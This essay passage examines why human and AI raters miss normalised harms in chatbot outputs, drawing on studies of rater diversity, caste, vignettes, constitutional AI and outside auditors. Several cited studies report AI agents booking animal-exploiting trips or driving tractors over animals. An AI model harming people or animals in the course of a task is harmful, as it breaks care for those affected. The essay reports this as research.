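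Rastogi and colleagues also compared the varied pool with raters trained in safety policy, and found that the trained raters missed a large share of the bias that the varied pool reported. This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the researchers had favoured images that split the trained raters or that most of them had passed. For 759 of the 1,000 images, at most two of the five trained raters had said "unsafe", so their majority verdict was already "safe" before the varied pool saw the images.

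### What the extra flags would cost

Rastogi and colleagues paid each rater $22.50 for about 50 images, about 45 cents per image. A panel of five raters from one group costs $2.25 per image, or about $1,010 for all 450 bias images. If the panel finds 24 to 28 harmful images that other raters passed, each one costs roughly $36 to $42 to find, before platform fees and the cost of replacing careless raters.

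That is cheap for a company that trains AI models, but DIVE's images came from people trying to produce harmful ones. If only one ordinary output in 1,000 contained a harm that this group would notice and others wouldn't, the same panel would cost $2,250 for each harm it caught. The developer also doesn't know in advance which group will notice a problem, and paying for panels from all five ethnic groups would multiply the bill by five. Someone would also have to review the flags, some of which would be mistakes.

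### Giving the item to people who have been through it

A developer could spend less by sending each item only to people with relevant experience. In *The Uli Dataset*, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) went further and let such people help define the harm in a collection of Indian social media posts. They wanted to build a browser tool that hides abuse from the women and LGBTQ people who receive it.

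The team first interviewed more than 30 activists and researchers in South Asia. Four team members then labelled small batches of posts for three months and used their disagreements to write a guideline. Next they brought in outside activists and researchers, most of whom had faced abuse or worked with people who had. These annotators worked in pairs on 100 posts at a time and discussed every disagreement.

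The discussions revealed that annotators, who didn't know who had received each post, were each imagining a different recipient. The team therefore split the question in two, asking whether a post was gendered abuse if it was aimed at a woman or LGBTQ person, and whether it was gendered abuse if it was not aimed at one. For about a quarter of the posts, at least one annotator answered the two questions differently. With a single question, those differences would have looked like noise.

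Sixteen of the original 20 annotators stayed to the end, and together they labelled between 7,600 and 8,000 posts in each of Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. They still disagreed a good deal, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.26 to 0.49 on the two questions about gendered abuse.

Arora and colleagues didn't have ordinary raters label the same posts, so we can't tell how many extra harms the activists caught. An earlier study by Zeerak Waseem compared feminist activists with amateurs. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better, but the amateurs were more likely to call a post hate speech. People with more experience of a harm may be better at recognising it without flagging more posts.

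*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, includes a direct test of matching raters to the group targeted. For the study, 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules, often by getting it to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group. Two members of that group then judged each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their answers. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third member read both explanations and gave a verdict, and the researchers kept all three judgments.

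For comparison, the researchers also gave some of the conversations to people outside the group. Members reported hate speech in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. (The paper gives outsiders' overall rate as 39% in one place and 30% in another, and neither fits with 41% for both rules.)

The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to pass a reply because it included a disclaimer, and to flag one that failed to challenge something offensive the user had said. So each group caught things the other let through. The harms that members caught seem closer to normalised ones, because a stereotype that sounds like a compliment is rarely heard as an attack.

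Matching raters to the group a comment is about doesn't always raise the number of flags. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) examines a large collection of comments about people of colour. White annotators gave them an average hate score of 0.07 and other annotators 0.03, a negligible difference on a scale where scores typically varied by more than two points. "People of colour" is a very loose match, though, since it pairs an Asian American rater with a comment about Black people.

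### Predicting the people who aren't there

If the right raters are scarce, a model trained on the few available might predict how they would rate everything else. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built such a system from two models. One identifies the group a comment targets. The other predicts how offensive a particular person would find the comment, based on that person's demographics and answers about their life online. Together, they estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the comment.

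The researchers tested the new system on the American toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected. A model given no information about the raters missed the targeted group's average rating by 0.76 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and the new system missed it by 0.59. But when the researchers checked 100 comments by hand, they found that the system had named exactly the right groups for only 58%.

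Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose the group. Their model learns how each annotator in a dataset tends to rate. The developer then specifies a jury of 12, for instance one that is half women and a quarter Black. The system repeatedly picks annotators who fit, predicts how each would rate a new comment and combines the predictions.

The gain was largest for annotators whose ratings the ordinary model predicted least accurately. Jury learning reduced the average error from 0.90 points to 0.61 for all annotators, and from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators. Most of the improvement came from learning about individuals, since a version given only each annotator's group memberships had an error of 0.81.

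Moderators of online communities also designed juries for the study. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original dataset implied, and changed the verdict on 14% of comments. A changed verdict doesn't necessarily mean the jury caught a harm, since a different jury can also clear a comment.

Another advantage of jury learning over a majority vote is that it can take account of how strongly people object. It classes a comment as toxic if the jury's average score is above 1. If ten jurors would give a comment 0.5 and two would give it 4, the average is 1.08, so the comment is classed as toxic even though only two jurors would score it above 1.

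Both systems depend on what the original researchers recorded about their annotators. A developer can't seat former kitchen trainees on a jury if nobody asked the annotators where they had worked. Fleisig and colleagues' system might not even identify kitchen trainees as a target, because it learned to recognise targets from examples of hate speech, and a training plan for a junior cook doesn't read like hate speech. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using such predictions to decide where to collect more human ratings, rather than as a replacement for human ratings.

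### Caste, and the differences recruiters don't record

Whoever recruits a varied pool has to decide which differences to include. DIVE's results suggest that even a standard category can be too coarse. The study divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.38 for Black raters aged 18 to 27 and 1.06 for those aged 44 and over. A recruiter who filled the places for Black raters with older people would miss much of what was distinctive about the younger ones.

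DIVE didn't sample raters by caste at all. A caste is a ranked group that a person is born into, and caste shapes work, marriage and daily life across much of South Asia. Dalits, whom higher castes long treated as "untouchable", make up about 17% of India's population. DIVE's "South Asian" category also included Southeast Asians, so a Dalit, a Brahmin from the top of the caste hierarchy and a Filipino would all have been placed in the same category.

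For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalised Indian communities. Nearly all said the people who build AI are very distant from those communities. One legal researcher said that Brahmins in Silicon Valley "are not questioning the social structure they grew up in", and that white colleagues don't understand caste well enough to spot obvious harms. If that is right, both groups could pass the same harmful answer, insiders because it seems normal to them and outsiders because they don't know enough about caste to see the harm. But these are informed opinions about engineers, and the interviews didn't test anyone's ratings.

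Suppose a family in Delhi asks a chatbot how to divide the housework between two helpers. The chatbot suggests that the one who cleans the toilets should stay out of the kitchen and away from the baby. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes households that impose these restrictions on lower-caste helpers. An upper-caste rater might have grown up with the arrangement, and an American rater might assume it is about hygiene. The answer never mentions caste, so neither rater has an obvious reason to question it.

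Datasets about Indian stereotypes have often sought variety in traits other than caste. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022) used six annotators chosen for a mix of gender and region. *IndiBias* (2024) describes its five annotators by gender, age and education, and gives the religion of three. All five had studied computing. A pool that meets these descriptions could be entirely upper-caste.

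Asking annotators about their caste can be risky, though, since Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a persecuted group may not be safe if they identify themselves. Recruiters can't reliably guess caste from surnames either, because some surnames occur in both upper and lower castes, and the hierarchy varies from place to place. But not asking also has risks. An essay in The India Forum (2026) argues that when institutions push caste out of view, bias becomes easier to defend as neutral judgement. It cites a 2007 study in which researchers sent identical job applications to more than 500 Indian companies. Applicants with Dalit surnames got callbacks at about two-thirds the rate of those with upper-caste surnames. A company that hires raters in the same way could end up with few Dalit raters without deciding to exclude them.

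Crowd-work platforms further limit the choice of raters. *AfriHate* (2025), which collected abusive posts in African languages, couldn't find suitable annotators on the usual sites and had to recruit and train native speakers. Working directly with communities can also bring in terms that standard resources lack. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) collected slurs against Dalits and dark-skinned people in India, and found that existing databases had no offensiveness scores for many of these local terms.

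Even a well-chosen pool of raters would miss some caste harms. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) reports asking three models to name the most intelligent engineer in an office or the head of a research lab. The models repeatedly chose surnames associated with dominant castes, such as Sharma, and never a Dalit one. Calling one engineer Sharma is unobjectionable, so a Dalit rater who saw one answer at a time would have nothing to flag.

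### When the affected group passes it, or loses the vote

People may also accept a harm done to them. Some of the Guinean mothers did, and the two Los Angeles raters who had been arrested or jailed may have too. It can be hard to tell from the ratings alone whether members of a group have accepted a harm or are correcting an outsider's mistake.

*Suum Cuique* (2022) lists comments that classifiers or other annotators had called offensive but two South Asian annotators had not. One comment only swears about biryani, and the South Asian annotators were surely right about it. Another praises dark-skinned South Asian women in crude sexual terms. The annotators may have seen it as a welcome change from the usual prejudice against dark skin, or they may have been used to men talking about women like that.

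Arora and colleagues recruited activists, who are less likely than other raters to have accepted the harm because they have usually spent years objecting to it. Activists also tend to define abuse broadly. Those in the study said they didn't mind if the tool hid too much, which makes sense for someone who wants a break from threats, but a chatbot that refused harmless requests as readily would annoy most of its users.

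A majority vote can discard an objection even when the right person is in the pool and raises it. In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, three annotators judged whether each of 2,556 associations between an Indian region and a trait was a stereotype. At least one annotator said yes to 473, but two or more did so for only 86, so a majority rule would have discarded more than four-fifths of the associations that anyone recognised as stereotypes. Some of the lone votes were probably mistakes, but others may have come from the only annotator who knew the region. The researchers kept the individual answers, so others can still check.

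Many projects still use majority vote. *AfriHate* sought out native speakers, then settled its final labels by majority vote. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) describes a majority vote among three graduate students as a way to ensure fairness. Arora and colleagues published every annotator's labels but used majority vote to grade the classifiers they trained. This grading would have penalised a classifier for recognising abuse that only one of three activists had seen.

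STAR avoids this problem because everyone who votes on a conversation, including the third person who helps settle a disagreement, belongs to the targeted group. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the same method for caste. But STAR can match raters to a conversation because its instructions specify which group the attacker should target. Nobody would have labelled the question about household helpers as a question about caste, so the answer would have gone to whichever raters were free.

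## Would different questions, or AI raters, catch what people miss?

The available raters might well have approved the advice about the household helpers, but almost any of them could have said whether it included an instruction for one helper to keep away from the baby. A developer who can't find raters with the right background can ask its existing raters a different question, or give the job to an AI model with written principles. Either way, someone has to decide what to ask or which principles to write.

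### Asking about the act

A labelling question such as "Is this answer harmful?" makes the rater both notice what the answer recommends and judge it. Behaviour questions leave out the judging. For the Delhi answer, a form might include these three:

1. Does the answer tell a worker to stay away from a room or a person?
2. Does the restriction apply to one worker but not another?
3. Does the answer give a reason for the difference, such as an infection?

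If a rater ticked yes, yes and no, the answer would go to a reviewer. An upper-caste rater who grew up with the arrangement should tick the same boxes as a Dalit rater, so the form could catch a harm that everyone in the pool accepts. In the surveys on hazing and harassment, many more people reported the acts than called them hazing or harassment. But a developer would still have to think of an act before the form could ask about it.

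*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of split using invented rules. The researchers wrote an office dress code, a school meals policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each was based on three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of crowd workers read the rule and said whether a photograph or comment broke it. A second group did not see the rule and said only which features were present. The researchers counted a violation if at least one was present. Each group gave 20 judgements on each of 2,000 items per rule.

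The questions about features produced more violations for all four rules. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Part of the difference may arise because a worker who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. But workers who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. They may have been reluctant to say yes because they knew it would count as a violation. If so, a developer should ask behaviour questions without telling raters how the answers will be used.

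Balagopalan and colleagues treat the extra violations as errors because they wanted models that judge as people do. That makes sense for a dress code, since someone can notice that a skirt is short and still think it suits the office. But when people have learned to accept a harm, their leniency may be the error. The experiment can't test this, because none of its rules was about an accepted harm. The effect was also weakest for the forum comments, the closest thing in the study to a chatbot's answer. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on only 3.5% of them, compared with 37.8% of the meals.

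A longer list of questions could cover more harms, but it would also produce more false alarms. If raters wrongly say yes to each question 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, raters using a list of 50 questions would flag about 39% of harmless answers (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A broad question such as "Would this frighten or humiliate anyone?" would replace many narrow ones, but answering it requires the judgement that the narrow ones were meant to avoid.

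### Fixed scenarios as a common ruler

Some raters recognise a harm but don't consider it severe enough to flag. Survey researchers can measure this threshold with anchoring vignettes, a method King, Murray and colleagues (2004) described in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party, yet they reported having less say than the Chinese respondents.

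Everyone also rated how much say five fictional people had, all of whom lacked clean drinking water. They ranged from Alison, whose candidate was about to win an election, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say lower than Moses's. When the researchers replaced each person's self-rating with its position among that person's ratings of the five fictional people, the ranking of the two countries reversed.

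The same method could work for AI outputs, although King and colleagues designed it for people describing themselves. Suppose an office worker and a cook score the kitchen answer and three fixed scenarios from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful), and the developer flags anything that scores 4 or more.

| What they rate | Office worker | Cook |
|---|---|---|
| A boss tells a trainee bluntly, in private, that their work is poor | 2 | 0 |
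| A boss calls a trainee stupid in front of two colleagues | 5 | 1 |
| A boss throws a pan at a trainee | 9 | 5 |
| The chatbot's kitchen answer | 4 | 3 |

On the raw scores, the office worker flags the kitchen answer and the cook passes it. King and colleagues' recoding gives an answer a 1 if the rater scored it below the mildest scenario, a 2 if equal to it, a 3 if between the mildest and the middle one, and so on up to 7. The office worker's score becomes a 3 and the cook's becomes a 5. So the cook, who seemed more lenient, ranks the answer worse than the public insult, while the office worker ranks it milder.

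This could expose some shared misses. If every rater were a cook like this one, they would all pass the kitchen answer. But if company policy already banned advice to insult trainees in public, they would still rank the kitchen answer as worse than something the company prohibits.

The recoding depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that a rater uses the scale the same way for the scenarios and for the answer. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all raters see the same amount of harm in each scenario, apart from random error. Normalisation can break the second assumption. The cook may have given the public insult a 1 because insults seem harmless in that kitchen, not because the cook gives low scores to everything. The recoding can't distinguish between these explanations, so if the first is right, it would make the cook seem more worried about the kitchen answer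 than they are.

Vignettes also don't help when raters have learned to see the harm in the answer as normal, but not the harms in the vignettes. A chef who thinks insults and flying pans are abuse, but that a public dressing-down is training, would rank the kitchen answer below all three vignettes. The method therefore works better for raters whose threshold for harm has shifted than for those whose concept of harm is distorted. King and colleagues also tried asking people to pick the vignette closest to their own situation, but this worked less well, partly because people had trouble keeping all the vignettes in mind.

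### What a statistical model can recover

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, combined narrower questions with shared examples. They had 11,143 American crowd workers judge social media comments on ten questions, which covered insults, dehumanisation and calls for violence, among other things. Each worker rated 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set, so the researchers could compare workers who otherwise read different material. For a yes-or-no question, their model simplifies to:

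log-odds of a yes = θ − δ − α

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the question is, and α is the rater's threshold. If θ is 1.5 and δ is 0.5, a rater with a threshold of 0 says yes 73% of the time, and one with a threshold of 2 says yes 27% of the time. Once the developer knows both thresholds, it can correct for them.

But if we add 1 to every comment's hatefulness and 1 to every rater's threshold, the model's predictions stay the same. The model therefore can't distinguish tolerant raters reading vicious comments from strict raters reading mild ones. It measures each rater's threshold only relative to the others, so it can detect one lenient rater in a strict pool but can't detect when the whole pool is lenient.

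### Asking raters to examine themselves

Another option is to ask raters how their own background affects what they see. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, call this reflexive annotating. They tried it with 30 crowd workers and interviewed five of them afterwards. The workers described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted passages and explained how their background had shaped their reactions.

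One worker, a Black woman, rated the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection she noticed that asking for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who spoke it perfectly. Another Black woman wrote that the beauty advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin. In skincare advertising, "fairness" often means pale skin, and a third Black woman objected that the advertisement treated skin that wasn't white as inferior. Reflection helped the first woman see a problem, but the second still welcomed the line after thinking about her own experience.

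Every worker did the reflection, so we can't tell how much it helped, or whether simply rereading the text would have worked as well. The researchers wrote both texts with obvious cues about fairness, and they didn't count how many harms the workers caught or missed. The form suggested 11 aspects of identity, including class and religion, but not occupation. Workers could add their own, but a cook might not have thought to add their job.

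The method is also slow. Workers took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, so each pair of texts cost about £4.80. Some found it upsetting to revisit bad memories, and others wrote almost nothing. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for difficult or high-stakes cases. It could also help developers assign items to raters. One worker admitted that she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people, so a developer could send items about disability to someone else, although raters can only report blind spots they already suspect they have.

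### Giving an AI model written principles

The original version of Anthropic's constitutional AI, from 2022, had five steps:

1. The developer writes a list of principles.
2. A model answers a provocative question, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it.
3. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and an AI rater picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle.
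5. The developer uses those choices in place of human ones for the rest of the RLHF process.

If one of the principles were to avoid advice that demeans people, an AI rater might prefer a kitchen plan without the public dressing-down.

AI raters might catch harms that people miss, because a model has never trained in a kitchen and doesn't depend on a client for income. It can also apply dozens of principles to every answer without fatigue. But it learned from text written by people who did train in kitchens, and often from the ratings of people who saw nothing wrong with how those kitchens were run, so it may miss the same harms.

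*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) gave nine AI models the same ten questions about hate speech that Kennedy and colleagues had given people. The models ranked comments in much the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.92). But relative to milder questions, such as whether a comment was disrespectful, the models had a much higher threshold than people for flagging it as dehumanising a group or calling for violence or genocide. Replacing people with models could therefore mean fewer flags on the most serious questions, despite the similar rankings. In a wider comparison of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds. They may read the questions more literally, and the finding doesn't show that people had set the right threshold.

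### Farmed animals as the hard case

Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot how to stop piglets biting each other's tails, and it recommends cutting the tails off in the first few days of life, without pain relief. This is routine on many pig farms. Most people a developer could hire eat meat, and many would pass the answer as ordinary farming advice. People disagree about whether raising animals for food is a serious wrong, so we can't simply count each pass as a mistake. But the case is a good test of whether an AI rater can go beyond a norm that most human raters share.

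In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues gave 17 models 1,003 statements that the researchers considered speciesist, meaning they discriminate against animals because of their species. The statements included praise for a pigskin jacket and a description of goose liver as a delicacy. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong.

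| Use of animals | Judged morally wrong |
|---|---|
| Fur | 49% |
| Hunting | 38% |
| Leather | 30% |
| Meat | 28% |

This order follows Western custom, in which fur is controversial and meat is normal. The models seem to have recognised speciesism without seeing anything wrong with it, like a chef who recognises that a plan involves shouting but doesn't object. But the test had no harmless statements, so a model that called everything speciesist would have scored 100%. The researchers also gave the models no written principles, so the results show what AI raters do by default. The models are at least a year old, but newer versions of the same model weren't consistently more critical than older ones.

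Jotautaitė and colleagues also compared seven models with people who had taken part in earlier studies. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesist attitudes, Americans averaged about 3.6 and the models ranged from 1.8 to 3.3. But when the models had to save one of two sinking boats, they nearly always chose one human over up to 100 dogs or pigs. Adults favoured humans less strongly than the models did, and children aged five to nine less strongly still. The children's answers fit the idea that people learn the norm of favouring humans as they grow up, although adults may also give more thought to a person's family and dependants.

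### When models act instead of answering questions

A model can rate a practice as wrong in a questionnaire and still help with it during a task. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book trips for enthusiastic customers in 13 scenarios. Each scenario offered at least one activity that the researchers classed as exploiting animals. A model choosing at random would have avoided those activities 65% of the time, and none of the ten did better. The harmful activity was always the closest match to the customer's request, so this result alone doesn't show indifference to animals.

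The differences between activities are more informative. On average, the models avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time and a camel ride in Morocco 2%. They tended to avoid an activity more often when a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58). With only 13 scenarios, this is weak evidence that AI raters may be better at spotting an accepted harm once people have started arguing about it.

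In a second version, the models worked for a travel company that said it favoured experiences that were good for people, animals and places. The rate at which they avoided the harmful activities rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and by 48 on average. This is fairly close to a test of written principles, although the models were booking trips rather than rating answers. The principle also mentioned animals, so whoever wrote it had already thought of the harm.

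*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) used a principle that didn't mention animals. Nine models drove tractors in a harvest game. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it or steer around it, which usually took a little extra fuel. In one version, the instructions said the team would also be scored on its morality, without defining what counted as moral, and ended with a reminder to behave as a moral agent should. Five of the six reasoning models then killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without those two additions, all six killed more than 84%.

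So a very general principle can make a large difference. But most people would steer around a pig if they could, so the models only had to apply an ordinary norm rather than question one. Adding just four lines about how the tractor worked also weakened the effect. With those lines, Claude Sonnet 5 killed 18% of the animals it met instead of 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash killed 39% instead of 4%. An AI rater's instructions could easily contain far more operating detail than that.

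Developers can train a model to give animals more weight, but the change may not last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% when trained on questions and answers instead. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that standard helpfulness and safety tests don't detect this kind of loss. A developer could therefore update its AI rater, see good results on the usual tests, and not realise that the rater had stopped flagging a harm.

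The travel, tractor and training studies all involved Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, an organisation that works to make AI models more compassionate. Its researchers have a stake in which activities count as harmful, and they say independent experts should check the classifications in the travel study.

### Who writes the questions and principles

Questions about behaviour are more likely to catch harms that raters all miss, because a rater can report an act without disapproving of it. AI raters could make long lists of such questions affordable, though someone would still have to deal with the false alarms. A model given a broad principle might also flag a harm that nobody had listed, but it would have to recognise that the principle applied. The travel and farming results suggest that it often wouldn't when most people accept the practice.

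Either way, the few people who write the questions or principles gain a lot of influence. If they see nothing wrong with cutting piglets' tails, they probably won't write a question about it, and thousands of careful raters will never get the chance to report it. Anthropic writes the principles for its own models, so its staff are in this position. An outsider can at least read a published list of principles or questions and say what is missing, which is much harder with a million anonymous ratings. A pig farmer and an animal rights campaigner would probably agree that a chatbot had recommended cutting off a piglet's tail without pain relief, but they might never agree on whether raters should be asked about it.

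## Do outside auditors see what insiders miss?

A company whose staff no longer notice a harm could bring in an outside auditor, who is not part of the company or answerable to its managers and so has had less chance to pick up its habits. Nobody seems to have tested whether such auditors catch harms that AI raters have learned to accept. The nearest evidence comes from maternity wards, factories and polluting plants, where researchers could compare an outsider's report with another source.

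### Two accounts of 1,536 births

*Comparing observed occurrence of mistreatment during childbirth with women’s self-report* (Mehrtash, Bohren and colleagues, 2023) compares two accounts of the same births in Ghana, Guinea and Nigeria. An observer stayed with each woman from admission until two hours after the birth and used a structured form to record what staff did. Up to eight weeks later, an interviewer asked the mother in private about the same kinds of treatment.

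*How women are treated during facility-based childbirth in four countries* (Bohren, Mehrtash and colleagues, 2019) describes its observers as women trained in research methods, none of whom was a health worker or clinical student. They had less professional reason to see a slap as normal than the nurse-midwives who observed in the Dar es Salaam study, though they may still have grown up hearing that midwives slap.

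| Physical abuse | Observer recorded it | Observer didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mother reported it | 83 | 107 |
| Mother didn't | 142 | 1,204 |

Observers recorded physical abuse of 225 women (15%) and mothers reported 190 cases (12%). These totals are similar, but only 83 women were on both lists. The two sources gave the same answer for 84% of women, mostly because neither recorded abuse for 1,204 of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at only about 0.31.

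Mehrtash and colleagues treat the mother's report as the standard because they regard mistreatment as something the woman experiences and can best describe. By that standard, the observers had a sensitivity of 44%, and the 142 cases that only they recorded count as false alarms. This makes sense for whether a woman felt humiliated, but less sense for a slap, which can happen whether or not she mentions it later. With the observers as the standard, the mothers' sensitivity would be 37%.

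The results also varied a lot with what the observers were looking for.

| What happened | Observers recorded | Mothers reported | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff slapped, pinched, punched or hit her | 148 | 92 | 46 |
| Staff pushed down hard on her abdomen | 34 | 62 | 22 |
| Staff did a vaginal examination without her consent | 521 | 607 | 377 |
| Staff showed stigma or discrimination | 9 | 57 | 2 |
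| She asked for pain relief | 108 | 281 | 50 |

Observers recorded more slaps than mothers reported. Some mothers may have accepted being slapped, like the women in Guinea who thought it could save the baby. Others may not have noticed. Bohren and colleagues found that physical and verbal abuse peaked between 30 minutes before the birth and 15 minutes after it, when women have many other things to pay attention to.

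Observers did worst at spotting stigma, catching 2 of the 57 cases that mothers reported. Stigma covered negative comments about things like a woman's ethnicity, religion, age, marital status or education. A remark that hurts an unmarried teenager may sound like small talk to a stranger. Mehrtash and colleagues suggest that recognising stigma depends on the woman's identity and past experience, which an observer may not be able to see. The numbers are small, but they fit Weidinger and colleagues' finding that members of a targeted group objected more often to indirect references in chatbot conversations.

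The last row of the table is a reason not to explain every gap this way. Observers recorded only 50 of the 281 requests for pain relief that mothers remembered, even though noticing a request requires no moral judgement. Observers may have missed quiet requests, or mothers may have misremembered. Errors like these must account for some of the disagreement about abuse too.

Here 607 of 986 women reported examinations without consent, more than the observers recorded, so women in labour don't generally take such examinations for granted. Women in Dar es Salaam hardly ever reported them, which looked like normalisation, but the low reporting may be partly due to the wording of the question or the particular hospital.

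### How many cases did both sources miss?

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake from two incomplete catches. They mark the fish in the first catch, put them back, and count how many marked fish turn up in the second. The same method, called capture-recapture, works with two lists of people. Observers recorded 83 of the 190 women who reported physical abuse, or about 44%. If they caught the same share of all the women whom staff abused, then the 225 women on their list are about 44% of the total:

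225 × 190 / 83 ≈ 515

On this estimate, staff physically abused 515 of the 1,536 women, about a third. The two lists together contain 332 of them, so the abuse of the other 183 would appear in neither. Mehrtash and colleagues didn't make this calculation, and it could be badly wrong.

The estimate of 515 depends on every record being true. A mistaken record usually appears on only one list, so it raises the estimate by making that list longer without adding to the overlap. If half the records that appear on only one list were mistakes, removing them would lower the estimate to about 250.

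It also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a woman on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. A loud slap is probably more likely than a quiet pinch to appear on both lists, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. But an exhausted mother may miss what the observer easily sees, and an observer may miss pressure that the mother feels. That would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

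Acts that everyone accepts appear on neither list. If staff had treated another 100 women in a way that neither observers nor mothers would think to record, the counts of 225, 190 and 83 would be the same, and the formula would still give 515.

A developer could use the method to compare its own raters with outside auditors. Suppose the raters flag 60 harmful answers and the auditors flag 50, with 20 in common. Together they have found 90, but the formula gives an estimated total of 150, which means both groups missed 60. Someone would have to remove the mistaken flags first, but the developer would at least learn not to treat the 90 as a complete count.

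### Which factory inspectors record more violations?

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from factories abroad often hire auditing firms to check working conditions there. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a well-known standard. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of whom were trapped by barred windows and by locked exits, which are among the first things such an audit should find.

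In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company, to learn what affects an inspector's findings. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, adjusting for factors such as team size and the number of previous audits. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations, such as child labour, unpaid minimum wages or blocked exits.

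| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| An auditor on the team had inspected the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team was all female rather than all male | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed rather than all male | nearly 0.5 more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more courses | about 1 more |
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the brand | 0.6 fewer |

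The first result is what we would expect if outsiders gradually get used to a place. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors concentrate on what they looked at last time and come to share the managers' point of view. But the effect is small, about one violation in every three audits. Nobody reinspected the factories to check who was right, so some of the extra violations new teams recorded may have been trivial or mistaken. The company also assigned auditors by language and availability rather than at random.

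Auditors who were new to a factory recorded more violations, but inexperience in auditing didn't help. Teams whose longest-serving member had spent more years at the auditing company recorded more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before. Courses in skills such as spotting falsified payroll records also helped, while a graduate degree made no clear difference. The best inspector seems to be someone well trained who has seen many other factories but is new to the one being inspected.

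Female auditors' higher counts may be due more to what people told them than to what they noticed. Auditors said in interviews that most factory workers were women, most managers were men, and the workers spoke more openly to female auditors. This matters most for harms that leave no visible evidence. ISEAL's *‘Good intentions are not enough’*, an account of a workshop for auditors, describes problems that auditors had found by looking around or reading documents, such as a lack of separate toilets or the absence of a policy on sexual harassment. Harassment itself is much harder to find that way. An auditor who reads the kitchen answer has even less evidence, because there is no real trainee to question privately.

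### Auditors who knew the truth and didn't report it

An outsider who sees a problem may still have reasons to keep quiet. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a study in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants must hire auditors to measure their emissions. The plants chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

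The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Half kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the other half:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. They sent engineers to measure pollution again after a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

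Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

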